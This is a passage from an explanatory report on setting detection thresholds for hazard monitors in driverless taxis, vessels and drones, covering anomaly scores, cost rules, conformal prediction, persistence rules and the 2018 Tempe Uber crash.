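Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists drawn as arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain far more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The anomaly score depends only on the closest match:

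score = 1 − highest similarity to any of the 1,000 normal scenes

If the camera shows a ferry at a quay and the closest stored scene has a similarity of 0.91, the score is 0.09. If the quay is on fire and the closest match has a similarity of 0.70, the score is 0.30.

To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues measured how high the score gets for normal scenes. They removed each of the 1,000 stored scenes in turn and scored it against the other 999, a procedure known as leave-one-out, because a scene scored against the full record would match itself perfectly and get a score of 0. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the 1,000 scores, which was 0.2375. The monitor therefore flags a scene when its closest match has a similarity below 0.7625. In the example, it would flag the burning quay but not the ferry.

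They tested the monitor on 100 other normal images and on ten images they had edited to contain hazards, such as a dock on fire, sheets of ice and floating containers. It flagged all ten hazards and about 4% of the normal images. The 4% mostly reflects the choice of threshold, since a 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5% of new scenes that resemble the stored ones. On a vessel, a rate like this would cause many false alarms an hour. The ten detections are better evidence of how well the method separates hazards from normal scenes, although ten edited images are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

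The monitor processes 0.5 to 1 image per second, including the time to reach the VLM over the internet. A vessel at five knots moves about 2.5 to 5 metres between images, which may be acceptable in a harbour. A car at 108 km/h would move 30 to 60 metres. The onboard version by Sinha and colleagues replaces the VLM's sentence with a list of objects from OWL-ViT and uses a small language model, MPNet, for the embedding. Together these steps take about 53 milliseconds, so the monitor can process almost 19 images per second without an internet connection.

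MPNet is faster than Mistral, a language model roughly 64 times larger, but it misses more hazards. In the simulated driving test, MPNet caught 69% of hazards and Mistral caught 95%, both with a 5% false-alarm rate. Mistral takes about a third of a second per embedding on the same onboard computer. Both detection rates are somewhat optimistic because Sinha and colleagues gave the language models a correct list of objects from the simulator instead of OWL-ViT's output.

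Any error in the description carries through to the score. If GPT-4o describes the dive buoy as "a blue buoy in a calm harbour", the sentence will closely match normal scenes and the monitor won't raise an alert. The hazards Christensen and colleagues name from their test are large and conspicuous, so detecting them doesn't show that the monitor would detect a small flag.

The normal record can also cause errors. Sinha and colleagues found that a varied record improved accuracy more than a large one. With a record of a thousand summer images, a monitor might flag the first snowfall as an anomaly. Sinha and colleagues' monitor could also miss a dangerous flock of birds because its normal record included a single bird. The harbour monitor uses only the closest match, so one image of a burning boat left in the record by accident could cause it to miss later fires. Sinha and colleagues also tried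 scores based on the three, five or ten closest matches, which generally worked better than a single match when the record was small.

### Vision-language models that judge meaning

Unlike an anomaly monitor, a VLM can explain why a scene is dangerous. Developers do not have to train it specifically on diver's flags, because its large training set of text and images already includes explanations of what they mean.

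Christensen and colleagues tested this ability on 40 harbour scenes, with ten each of diver's flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, but the team added the fires and signs with an image model. Each VLM had to describe the hazard, explain its implications and suggest an action. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 against human-written descriptions. Recognising the hazard counted for half of the score, and the implications and action for a quarter each.

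| Model | Average mark | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 5.7 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.83 | 7.1 seconds |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.87 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 59 seconds |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better or faster. In this test, an extra 50 seconds of computing improved the mark by about 0.04, less than the margin of error.

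Marks differed widely between hazards, which the averages do not show. When Christensen and colleagues pooled the answers from all the models, the quarter with the lowest marks included 64% of the answers about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. The models often overlooked the flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy or marker. Some still gave sensible general advice, such as to slow down and keep clear, so an operator who read only the advice might assume that the model had recognised the flag.

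A VLM can also separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on this using written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi. For example, an aircraft on a known flight path was unusual but harmless, while a fighter jet was a reason to change plans. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it recommended a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it caught only 65% of the dangerous ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than chance, recommending a fallback for 52% of the dangerous anomalies and 46% of the harmless ones.

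### Why the slow model comes second

Step-by-step reasoning takes time. In the drone hardware tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to answer over the internet. If a car on a motorway relied on GPT-4 alone, it would be hundreds of metres past the place each assessment described by the time the assessment arrived.

One solution is to run the fast anomaly monitor on every image and call the slow model only when the monitor flags something. If the monitor flags 5% of normal images, the slow model doesn't have to process the other 95%, which also reduces the cost. While the slow model runs, the machine can slow down or prepare a safe alternative. In one test with a real drone, a computer keyboard on the ground triggered the fast monitor because no keyboard had been there before. The slow model, GPT-3.5, classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. When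 another drone was already on the landing spot, the slow model selected a different place to land.

The fast monitor can also be better at detecting that something is unusual. In the simulated driving test, GPT-4 classified each scene as normal or not from a list of the objects in it. It caught 74% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 19% of the normal scenes. The monitor with Mistral caught 95% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal scenes. It compared each scene with a record of the car's normal surroundings, while GPT-4 used only general knowledge. Developers could add such a record to GPT-4's instructions, but the extra length would make every call slower and more expensive.

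In the harbour version, the first stage is faster than the second-stage VLM but still not fast, because it calls GPT-4o for a one-sentence summary of every image. If the internet connection fails, the vessel loses both the anomaly monitor and the slower VLM.

The slow VLM can dismiss a false alarm from the fast monitor, but it can't catch a hazard that the monitor missed. If the monitor scores the diver's flag at 0.20, below the threshold of 0.2375, the system never passes it to the VLM, even if the VLM would have recognised it.

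## Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer first runs the classifier on recorded scenes, some with hazards and some without, and calculates the rates of missed detections and false alarms at each possible threshold. The developer then weighs a missed detection against a false halt, converts the false-alarm rate into false alarms per hour, and estimates how many of all alarms would be real. With enough recorded hazards, the developer can also put a statistical upper bound on the share of hazards the system misses.

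### The curve of detections and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of hazards that the system signals, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that it signals. Plotting the two rates at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Cost Curves* (2006) describes the usual layout, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

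In the taxi example, the classifier scored the three lane closures at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the three harmless scenes at 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1. Each row of the table is one point on the curve.

| Threshold | Closures detected | Harmless scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.38 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The developer can rule out some thresholds from the curve alone. A threshold of 0.65 detects more closures than 0.8 with no extra false alarms, and as many as 0.5 with one fewer false alarm. Similarly, 0.38 is better than 0.3. Choosing between the remaining two, 0.65 and 0.38, also requires judging whether detecting the closure in the rain is worth stopping for the cones on the parked lorry.

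Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless scene. In the example the area is 8/9, because the hazard scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The area is useful for comparing classifiers in general, but it averages performance over all false-alarm rates, including those no operator would accept. *Cost Curves* cites the objection that this average is worthless to someone who already knows which part of the curve matters.

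Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that the scores of hazards and harmless scenes would overlap even with unlimited data for choosing the threshold.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, C_F the cost of a false halt and C_M the cost of a missed detection. If the machine halts, the halt is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it continues, the expected cost is p × C_M. Halting is cheaper when:

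p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives p × (C_F + C_M) > C_F, so the machine should halt when:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a false halt on a quiet street causes little more than a short delay, and a missed detection is 999 times as harmful. The taxi should then stop when the probability of a hazard is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. On a motorway, a false halt can cause a rear-end collision, so the ratio might be only 99, which raises the threshold to 1/100, or 1%. Both ratios are invented, but in either case the taxi should sometimes stop when there is probably no hazard. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule and gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

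The simple rule assigns no cost to correct decisions, although the taxi also loses time when it stops for real cones. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes an alternative that dates from 1922. Acting costs C whether or not the hazard is real, and failing to act on a real hazard costs L, so the machine should halt when p is above C/L. The two rules agree if C_M is the extra cost of missing a hazard instead of stopping for it, L − C. If a halt costs 1 and a collision costs 100, C_M is 99 and both rules give a threshold of 1%. Elkan warns that people often measure the entries in a cost table from different baselines, which makes the entries inconsistent.

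The rule also needs a true probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score which only ranks cases is not enough. Developers can convert scores into probabilities by counting how many past scenes with a similar score contained a hazard, but they then have to correct for how common hazards were in those scenes. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, which is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard:

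odds on the road = odds from the classifier × (overall odds of a hazard on the road / overall odds of a hazard in the data)

Suppose half of the scenes in the data contain a hazard, and a score of 0.93 is an accurate probability of a hazard for scenes from that data. The odds of a hazard are 0.93/0.07, or about 13 to 1. If only one scene in 10,000 on the road contains a hazard, the odds fall to about 13 in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.13%. The taxi should stop for this scene on the quiet street but not on the motorway. The correction assumes that hazardous and harmless scenes each look the same on the road as in the data.

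### Who bears the costs

A false halt delays the passengers and the drivers behind, puts those drivers at risk of a collision, and takes up the company's staff time. A missed detection can kill a road worker or a diver who had no say in the threshold. The company sees the effects of false halts every day, but serious missed detections are rare and may affect it only through later legal claims. This probably gives companies an incentive to set the threshold too high, particularly while they have few accidents on record.

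People also disagree about the size of the costs. Elkan notes that costs can be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but the rule works only if they are all on one scale. People have not agreed on how many minutes of delay equal one injury. Luo and colleagues suggest that an unnecessary warning "might only be an inconvenience". That is reasonable for their system, which warns a human driver, but less so for a car that brakes by itself in fast traffic.

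A single ratio may not suit every scene. In Elkan's banking example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount paid, so it varies. The harm from a false halt similarly depends on whether a lorry is close behind the taxi, or whether the vessel would block a narrow channel. A developer could use a higher threshold in those places, if the machine can recognise them reliably.

The parties often don't need to agree on exactly how many times worse a missed detection is than a false halt. Cheng and colleagues' collision monitor caught 54% of dangerous frames at a simulated intersection with a 1% false-alarm rate, and 76% with a 5% rate. If one frame in 10,000 is dangerous and each frame is a separate decision, the 1% setting gives an average of 0.54 detections and 100 false alarms per 10,000 frames. It is worth using if a missed detection is more than about 185 times as bad as a false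 halt. Moving to the 5% setting adds 0.22 detections and 400 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 1,800. Someone who puts the ratio at 300 and someone who puts it at 1,500 would therefore both choose the 1% setting. If the ratio were 99, both settings would be worse than having no monitor.

These results depend on how rare dangerous frames are as well as on the costs. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best threshold depends only on the ratio of two products, one for each class: the class's frequency multiplied by the cost of misclassifying it. If dangerous frames become half as frequent, the best threshold changes as it would if each missed detection cost half as much.

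### From frames to hours

A false-alarm rate per frame can look low while the number of alarms is high, because the machine processes so many frames:

flagged frames per hour = false-alarm rate × frames per second × 3,600

The harbour monitor flagged about 4% of normal images and processes 0.5 to 1 image per second. At that speed, it would flag 72 to 144 images in an hour of normal operation. At 19 images per second and the same 4%, it would flag about 2,700. A faster classifier with the same threshold therefore flags more images per hour.

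At one image per second, the monitor could flag only one normal image in 3,600, or 0.028%, to keep to one flagged image an hour. Christensen and colleagues set their threshold from 1,000 normal images, which is too few for such a low rate. Even if they had set it at the highest of the 1,000 scores, about one new normal image in 1,000 could still exceed it, or 3.6 images an hour.

Many flagged frames can produce a single false alarm. If an unusual crane is in view for a minute, the monitor may flag 60 frames in a row, but the operator gets only one alarm if the system merges them. A false-alarm rate is therefore meaningful only if the developer says what counts as one alarm and what the rate's denominator is.

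Wang and Zhou (2026) show how much the unit matters in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, a study of people driving with Level 2 assistance. As a car closes on the vehicle ahead, their model estimates four times a second whether the assistance is about to disengage, usually because the driver is taking over. They measured false alarms over 1,268 periods of up to three seconds in which the assistance stayed on.

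When Wang and Zhou chose a threshold to produce false alarms in 5% of the quarter-second intervals, false alarms occurred in 5.3% of intervals but 10.0% of periods. The model detected 57.1% of the 308 disengagements at this threshold. When they aimed for false alarms in 5% of periods instead, false alarms occurred in 5.3% of periods, and detection fell to 48.0%. A developer could truthfully report the first threshold's false-alarm rate as about 5% or 10%, depending on whether they counted intervals or periods.

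One rate can't be converted into the other by multiplication, because false alarms tended to occur in the same periods. The periods in the study averaged about nine intervals. If false alarms had occurred independently in 5.3% of intervals, about 40% of periods that long would have contained at least one, but the actual figure was much lower. Neither rate can be converted into alarms per driving hour, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge, because they selected short periods and did not run the model on continuous driving.

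Some detections also come too late to be useful. At the threshold that gave false alarms in 5.3% of periods, the model detected only 29.2% of disengagements at least one second ahead.

### When real hazards are rare

Even a low number of false alarms per hour can greatly exceed the number of real alerts. Suppose a taxi meets one hazard in 100 hours, and its classifier detects every hazard but also raises one false alarm an hour. In 100 hours it produces one real alert and 100 false ones:

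share of alerts that are real = 1 / (1 + 100) = 0.99%

The classifier detects every hazard, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts are real. Hazards occur once per 100 hours on average, so for half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could raise only one false alarm in that time.

The cost rule may still favour such a system. If a missed detection costs 999 times as much as a false halt, missing one hazard costs far more than 100 false halts. If the ratio is 99, the 100 false halts cost slightly more than one missed detection. This assumes that 100 false alerts don't make the person who answers them take the real one less seriously.

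Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many events a model can detect when it may raise only one false alarm an hour. Their dataset, *BATON*, contains recordings of ordinary driving with Level 2 assistance. The models use the previous five seconds of data to predict whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. The test drivers were not in the training data.

The best model caught 28% of driver takeovers at one false alarm an hour. Allowing more false alarms helped little. The models caught about 27% of takeovers at one every two hours and 30% to 32% at two an hour. Few of the missed takeovers scored just below the threshold, so lowering it further would mostly add false alarms.

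These results are for takeovers rather than hazards, and drivers often take over for ordinary reasons. In Wang and Zhou's separate collection of 16,446 takeovers, about 60% were for turns, lane changes, or stops such as those at red lights. A driver who fails to notice a hazard may not take over, so the recordings can also miss the cases that matter most for safety.

The best BATON model also received the driver's pedal and steering inputs, which often begin before the assistance switches off, so it could recognise many takeovers already under way. When Wang and colleagues withheld those inputs and ended the recording at least one second before the driver acted, no model caught more than about 2% of takeovers at one false alarm an hour. A driverless taxi has no driver to provide such early signs, so the 28% does not estimate how well its hazard classifier would work.

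Takeovers are also far more common than hazards. The test recordings contained 217 takeovers in about 16 hours of assisted driving. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught about 61 of them and raised about 16 false alarms, so roughly four out of five alerts were correct. If there were only one event in 100 hours, the same false-alarm rate would mean that fewer than 1 in 100 alerts were correct.

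### A limit on missed detections

Developers can set a threshold without agreeing on costs or knowing how rare hazards are, if they decide what share of hazards the system may miss. Luo and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses only the order of the scores. The developer chooses a limit ε, such as 5%, and then:

1. Collects n hazards that the classifier did not use in training, and scores each one.
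2. Sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculates k, the whole part of ε × (n + 1).
4. Sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and has the system signal any score at or above it.

The chance of missing a new hazard is then at most ε. If the new hazard comes from the same pool as the n calibration hazards, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together. The system misses the hazard only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest k places. The probability of a place that low is k/(n + 1), which cannot exceed ε because k is at most ε × (n + 1).

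With 19 hazards and a 5% limit, ε × (n + 1) is exactly 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. With 18 hazards it is 0.95, and the whole part is 0. There is then no score to use as the threshold, and the only way to guarantee the limit is to signal all the time. The strictest possible limit is 1/(n + 1):

| Calibration hazards | Strictest limit on missed detections |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
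| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent rule, but counts from the other end of the list because its system gives hazards low scores. Luo and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit for their version of the procedure and suggest using about 30 hazards for a 5% limit.

The hazards have to be separate events, so a hundred frames of the same cones count as one hazard with one score. Luo and colleagues took a single sample from each recorded driving scene for this reason. The score should also come from a moment when a signal would still help. Feldman and colleagues used the data from 0.25 seconds before each simulated aircraft exceeded its safety limit, to give the pilot at least that much warning. For the taxi, the developer could use the highest score the cones receive while the taxi can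 still stop in time.

A hazard that the object detector never draws a box around must still be counted, with a score of 0. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some conformal methods adjust only the size of the boxes and leave the confidence threshold fixed. In a study of railway signals that used this approach, two of three detectors could not reach the target, because enlarging boxes doesn't help when the detector has drawn none.

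Luo and colleagues tested their method on recordings from self-driving research cars in Boston and Singapore. The system had to use a model's predictions of how everyone would move to warn when another road user was about to come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the share of missed cases stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. This is good evidence that the method works with little data. However, the recordings already identified the road users, so the system only had to predict their movement, which is easier than finding an unlabelled hazard.

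### What the limit leaves out

The limit on missed detections does not limit false alarms. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that predicts when a robot will fail to pick up an object. With a 5% limit on missed failures, the system raised false alarms on 11% of successful attempts. When they replaced its scores with random numbers, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95% of successful attempts. With random scores, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of hazards also flags about 95% of everything else.

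The limit is also an average over all the sets of hazards the developer might have collected. A developer who happens to collect 19 easy ones will set the threshold too high. With the threshold at the lowest of 19 scores, there is about a 14% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that the system will miss more than 10% of new hazards. To be 95% confident that it will miss no more than 5%, the developer needs to collect 59 hazards and set the threshold at the lowest score.

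For a company with many vehicles, missed detections may also come in groups. If one taxi misses a lane closure in fog, others in the same fog will probably miss theirs. Luo and colleagues accept that this makes the guarantee more reassuring for a single driver, who is unlikely to face more than one such collision, than for a fleet owner. They argue that misses were not strongly grouped in their driving data, because the miss rate varied little between 100 random splits. But the variance they report for a 6% limit is 0.0014, a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, which is large compared with 6%. Small test sets probably account for much of this variation.

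### When new hazards differ

The guarantee requires the calibration hazards and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) states a guarantee that requires exchangeability but holds for any embedding method and any data distribution.

Suppose a developer calibrates the taxi on 19 lane closures in dry daylight and sets the threshold at the lowest score, 0.55. In heavy rain, a closure might score only 0.4, and the taxi would drive on. If every closure in the rain scored below 0.55, the system would miss all of them, but the calculated miss rate would still be 5%.

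A mixture of hazards can hide a similar failure. If 5% of the calibration hazards are diver's flags, a vessel could miss every flag and still meet a 5% limit overall. The developer can calibrate each type of hazard separately, but then needs at least 19 of each for a 5% limit, and more to cover flags in fog as well as in sunshine. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions change, since about 50 unsafe cases were enough in most of their tests. The developer has to notice the change first, and collecting that many cases is practical for cars that come too close to each other but much harder for divers in a harbour.

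The threshold depends only on the hazards, so the guarantee still holds if hazards are much rarer on the road than in the recordings, as long as they look the same. The cost rule, however, needs a correction when the frequency of hazards changes.

Christensen and colleagues set their harbour monitor's threshold using normal images, so it has no such guarantee for missed detections. If they had calibrated it on their ten edited hazards, the lowest limit they could have guaranteed on the miss rate would have been about 9%, and only for similar hazards.

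### Setting both limits

Developers can apply the same method to normal operation to limit false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robots, takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of new successful runs will exceed it. For the taxi, an hour of normal driving could take the place of a run. With 99 recorded hours and a 10% limit, the developer finds the highest score in each hour and sets the threshold just above the tenth-highest of those 99 scores. No more than one new hour in ten should then contain a false alarm, however many frames the classifier processes.

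This limit also holds only if new driving resembles the recorded hours. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states that its limit on false alarms is only approximate when a robot attempts tasks not in the calibration data. A taxi that moves to a new district could have the same problem.

The two limits may conflict. Suppose the taxi's developer has 39 lane closures and wants to miss no more than 5%. The threshold can't be higher than the second-lowest score, 0.42. If the limit on false alarms requires a threshold above 0.55, no threshold meets both limits. One method in the robot study checks candidate thresholds against limits on both false alarms and detections that are late or missing, and selects none if they all fail. The developer then has to improve the classifier, relax one of the limits, or add a second check before the machine stops, such as waiting for repeated detections.

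## Confirming a detection before halting

A persistence rule, which waits for repeated detections, is the easiest second check to add because it needs no new sensor or model. The machine reacts to a flagged frame only when enough nearby frames also score above the threshold.

### Several frames in a row

Take a monitor that flags 4% of normal frames, as the harbour monitor did, and processes one frame per second. If the machine reacted to every flag, it would have about 140 false triggers an hour. Now suppose it reacts only to three flagged frames in a row, and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one frame makes an error in the next no more likely. The number of false triggers falls to:

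0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 3,600 ≈ 0.2 per hour

That is one false trigger every four or five hours, with the threshold unchanged.

The rule also delays real signals. In the two seconds between the first and third frames, the taxi travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and a car on the motorway travels 60 metres at 108 km/h. A missed frame restarts the count and lengthens the delay, and a detector that flags 90% of the frames showing a hazard will flag all of the first three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

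A "k out of n" rule allows gaps between flagged frames. It might require any three of the last five frames to be flagged. The table compares several rules for the same monitor and detector, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | False triggers per hour | Hazard signalled by third frame | By fifth frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 138 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of the last 3 | 11 | 97% | 99.7% |
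| 2 in a row | 5.5 | 89% | 99% |
| 3 of the last 5 | 1.2 | 73% | 99% |
| 3 in a row | 0.2 | 73% | 87% |

The best rule depends on how many frames the machine gets before it has to brake. If the taxi's classifier first recognises the cones at 80 metres, the taxi has about four seconds, or five frames. A rule that requires detections in three consecutive frames would then miss one closure in eight, while a rule that requires them in any three of the five would miss fewer than one in a hundred.

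A faster classifier confirms a detection sooner, but its consecutive frames are more alike. At 19 frames per second, three frames span about a tenth of a second, during which the scene hardly changes. Developers should therefore specify a minimum time or distance over which a detection must persist, as well as the number of frames.

### Adding up the evidence

Counting rules treat a score just above the threshold the same as a score of 0.99. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, weighs each frame by how much more often it would occur with a hazard than without one. In the example, a flagged frame has a ratio of 0.9/0.04, or 22.5, and an unflagged frame has a ratio of 0.1/0.96, or about 0.1. The software starts at 1 and multiplies by the ratio for each new frame. It signals a hazard if the product passes an upper limit, dismisses the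 scene if the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise waits for another frame. Wald's approximate limits are:

upper limit = (1 − missed-detection rate) / false-alarm rate

lower limit = missed-detection rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For a 5% missed-detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate per test, the upper limit is 950 and the lower limit is about 0.05. Two flagged frames give a product of 506, so the software waits for another frame. A third flagged frame raises the product to about 11,400, and the software signals a hazard. With one unflagged frame among them, the product is about 1,190, which is still above the upper limit. If the first two frames are unflagged, the product falls to 0.01, and the software dismisses the scene.

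Developers can use a separate ratio for each score, so that 0.99 counts for more than 0.51. A monitor that runs all day also needs to reset the product of these ratios to 1 whenever it falls below 1, because otherwise an hour of empty road would outweigh the first frames of a real hazard.

The product can also be used in the odds formula for rare hazards. If one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, the probability of a hazard is about 0.2% after one flagged frame, 5% after two and 53% after three. With the invented figures used earlier for the cost rule, the taxi should stop once that probability reaches 0.1% on a quiet street or 1% on a motorway. One flagged frame is therefore enough on the street and two are enough on the motorway, so a fixed rule of three in a row would make the taxi wait too long. But waiting does little harm while the cones are still far away, so the taxi can keep collecting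 frames until it would have to brake, then act on the evidence it has.

### When one error lasts for many frames

These calculations fail when errors come in groups. Suppose the monitor still flags 4% of normal frames, or 144 an hour, but the false flags come in 20-second stretches caused by low sun on wet asphalt. That makes about seven stretches an hour, each long enough to meet the three-in-a-row rule, so the machine has about seven false triggers an hour instead of 0.2. Wald's test does no better, because each frame of glare multiplies the product by 22.5 and the hazard soon appears practically certain.

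Grouped errors are common, as in Wang and Zhou's driver-takeover model. Fixed objects cause some of them because they stay in view for many frames. Trucking Dive reports that drivers of Freightliner trucks complained of sudden braking as they approached bridges and overhead signs.

Missed detections can also persist from frame to frame. A detector that flags 90% of hazard frames might flag every frame of nine closures out of ten and no frames of the tenth, in which case waiting for more frames won't help it detect the tenth.

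Developers should run the complete confirmation rule on continuous recordings of normal driving and count how often it triggers, rather than multiply per-frame error rates. They can also use the machine's own movement to check a detection. As a driverless taxi approaches, a real traffic cone stays at one place on the map, while a reflection usually shifts or disappears.

### Asking a second sensor

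A second type of sensor can catch errors that persistence rules cannot. For example, glare that blinds a camera for 20 seconds has little effect on radar. Suppose a camera wrongly flags 4% of frames and a lidar wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.04% of frames, or 1.4 an hour at one frame per second. But if each detects a hazard in 90% of frames, requiring both to agree lowers detection to 81%. Reacting to either sensor raises detection to 99% of frames but causes false alarms in about 5%. Fog can impair the camera and lidar together, which makes the 0.04% and 99% figures too optimistic.

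A second sensor should be able to cancel an alert only for hazards it can detect. Lidar can confirm that there is a solid object where the camera detects a cone. Radar may detect a dive buoy, but it can't identify the flag, so it can't rule out a diver. For dive-flag alerts, a second camera angle or a slower VLM would be a more useful check.

Developers also have to decide how the system should respond when its sensors disagree. Aslam and colleagues' test car made an emergency stop when its camera and lidar disagreed about a poster of a car. Treating disagreement as a false alarm would have avoided that stop, but it would also cancel the alert whenever one sensor missed a real obstacle.

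### Slowing while looking again

The machine can also brake gently at the first sign of a hazard while it keeps checking, then either brake harder or return to its normal speed. The table shows the effect for a car at 108 km/h that needs two seconds to confirm a detection and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| During the two seconds | Total distance to stop | Speed lost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
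| Keeps its speed | 173 m | None |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 156 m | 7 km/h |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 141 m | 14 km/h |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 113 m | 29 km/h |

Braking at 2 m/s² while the system confirms a detection recovers about half the distance lost by waiting. It also warns the drivers behind and gives the classifier more frames per metre of road.

The gentle braking stage needs its own persistence rule. If every flagged frame triggered it, the monitor in the example would make the car brake more than twice a minute. Requiring two flagged frames in a row would reduce this to five or six times an hour if errors were independent, and the car could reserve hard braking for longer runs of flagged frames.

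### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's output. The investigation concerned the main driving software rather than a separate hazard classifier, but deciding when to act on a detection is a problem for both.

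| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
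| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never identified that the woman was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

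For several seconds, the car had enough room to stop. According to the NTSB, it was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Braking at 4 m/s² from its speed of 72 km/h would have stopped it within 50 metres, so moderate braking would have been enough until about 2.7 seconds before impact. A car need not brake for every object in the next lane, but an object's steady movement across the lanes is a reason to brake. A persistence rule should therefore follow an object's position even when its label changes. If the rule requires the same label in every frame, the count keeps restarting for an object that is hard to classify.

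With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need for very hard or very abrupt braking. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator in the driver's seat took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

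The one-second delay probably mattered less than the earlier changes of classification. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop at its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². Reaching that rate instantly would have reduced the impact speed to just under 30 km/h. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been roughly 55 km/h.

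Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators contributed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's systems available during automated driving.

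### Braking for nothing

The US road safety regulator NHTSA has investigated the opposite failure, in which vehicles brake with nothing in the way. The vehicles had driver-assistance systems, with a person driving or supervising, and did not call a remote human. These cases still provide evidence of the effects of false halts in traffic.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of a crash | Latest recorded step |
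|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Upgraded in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded after a 2024 evaluation |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Information request in April 2026 |

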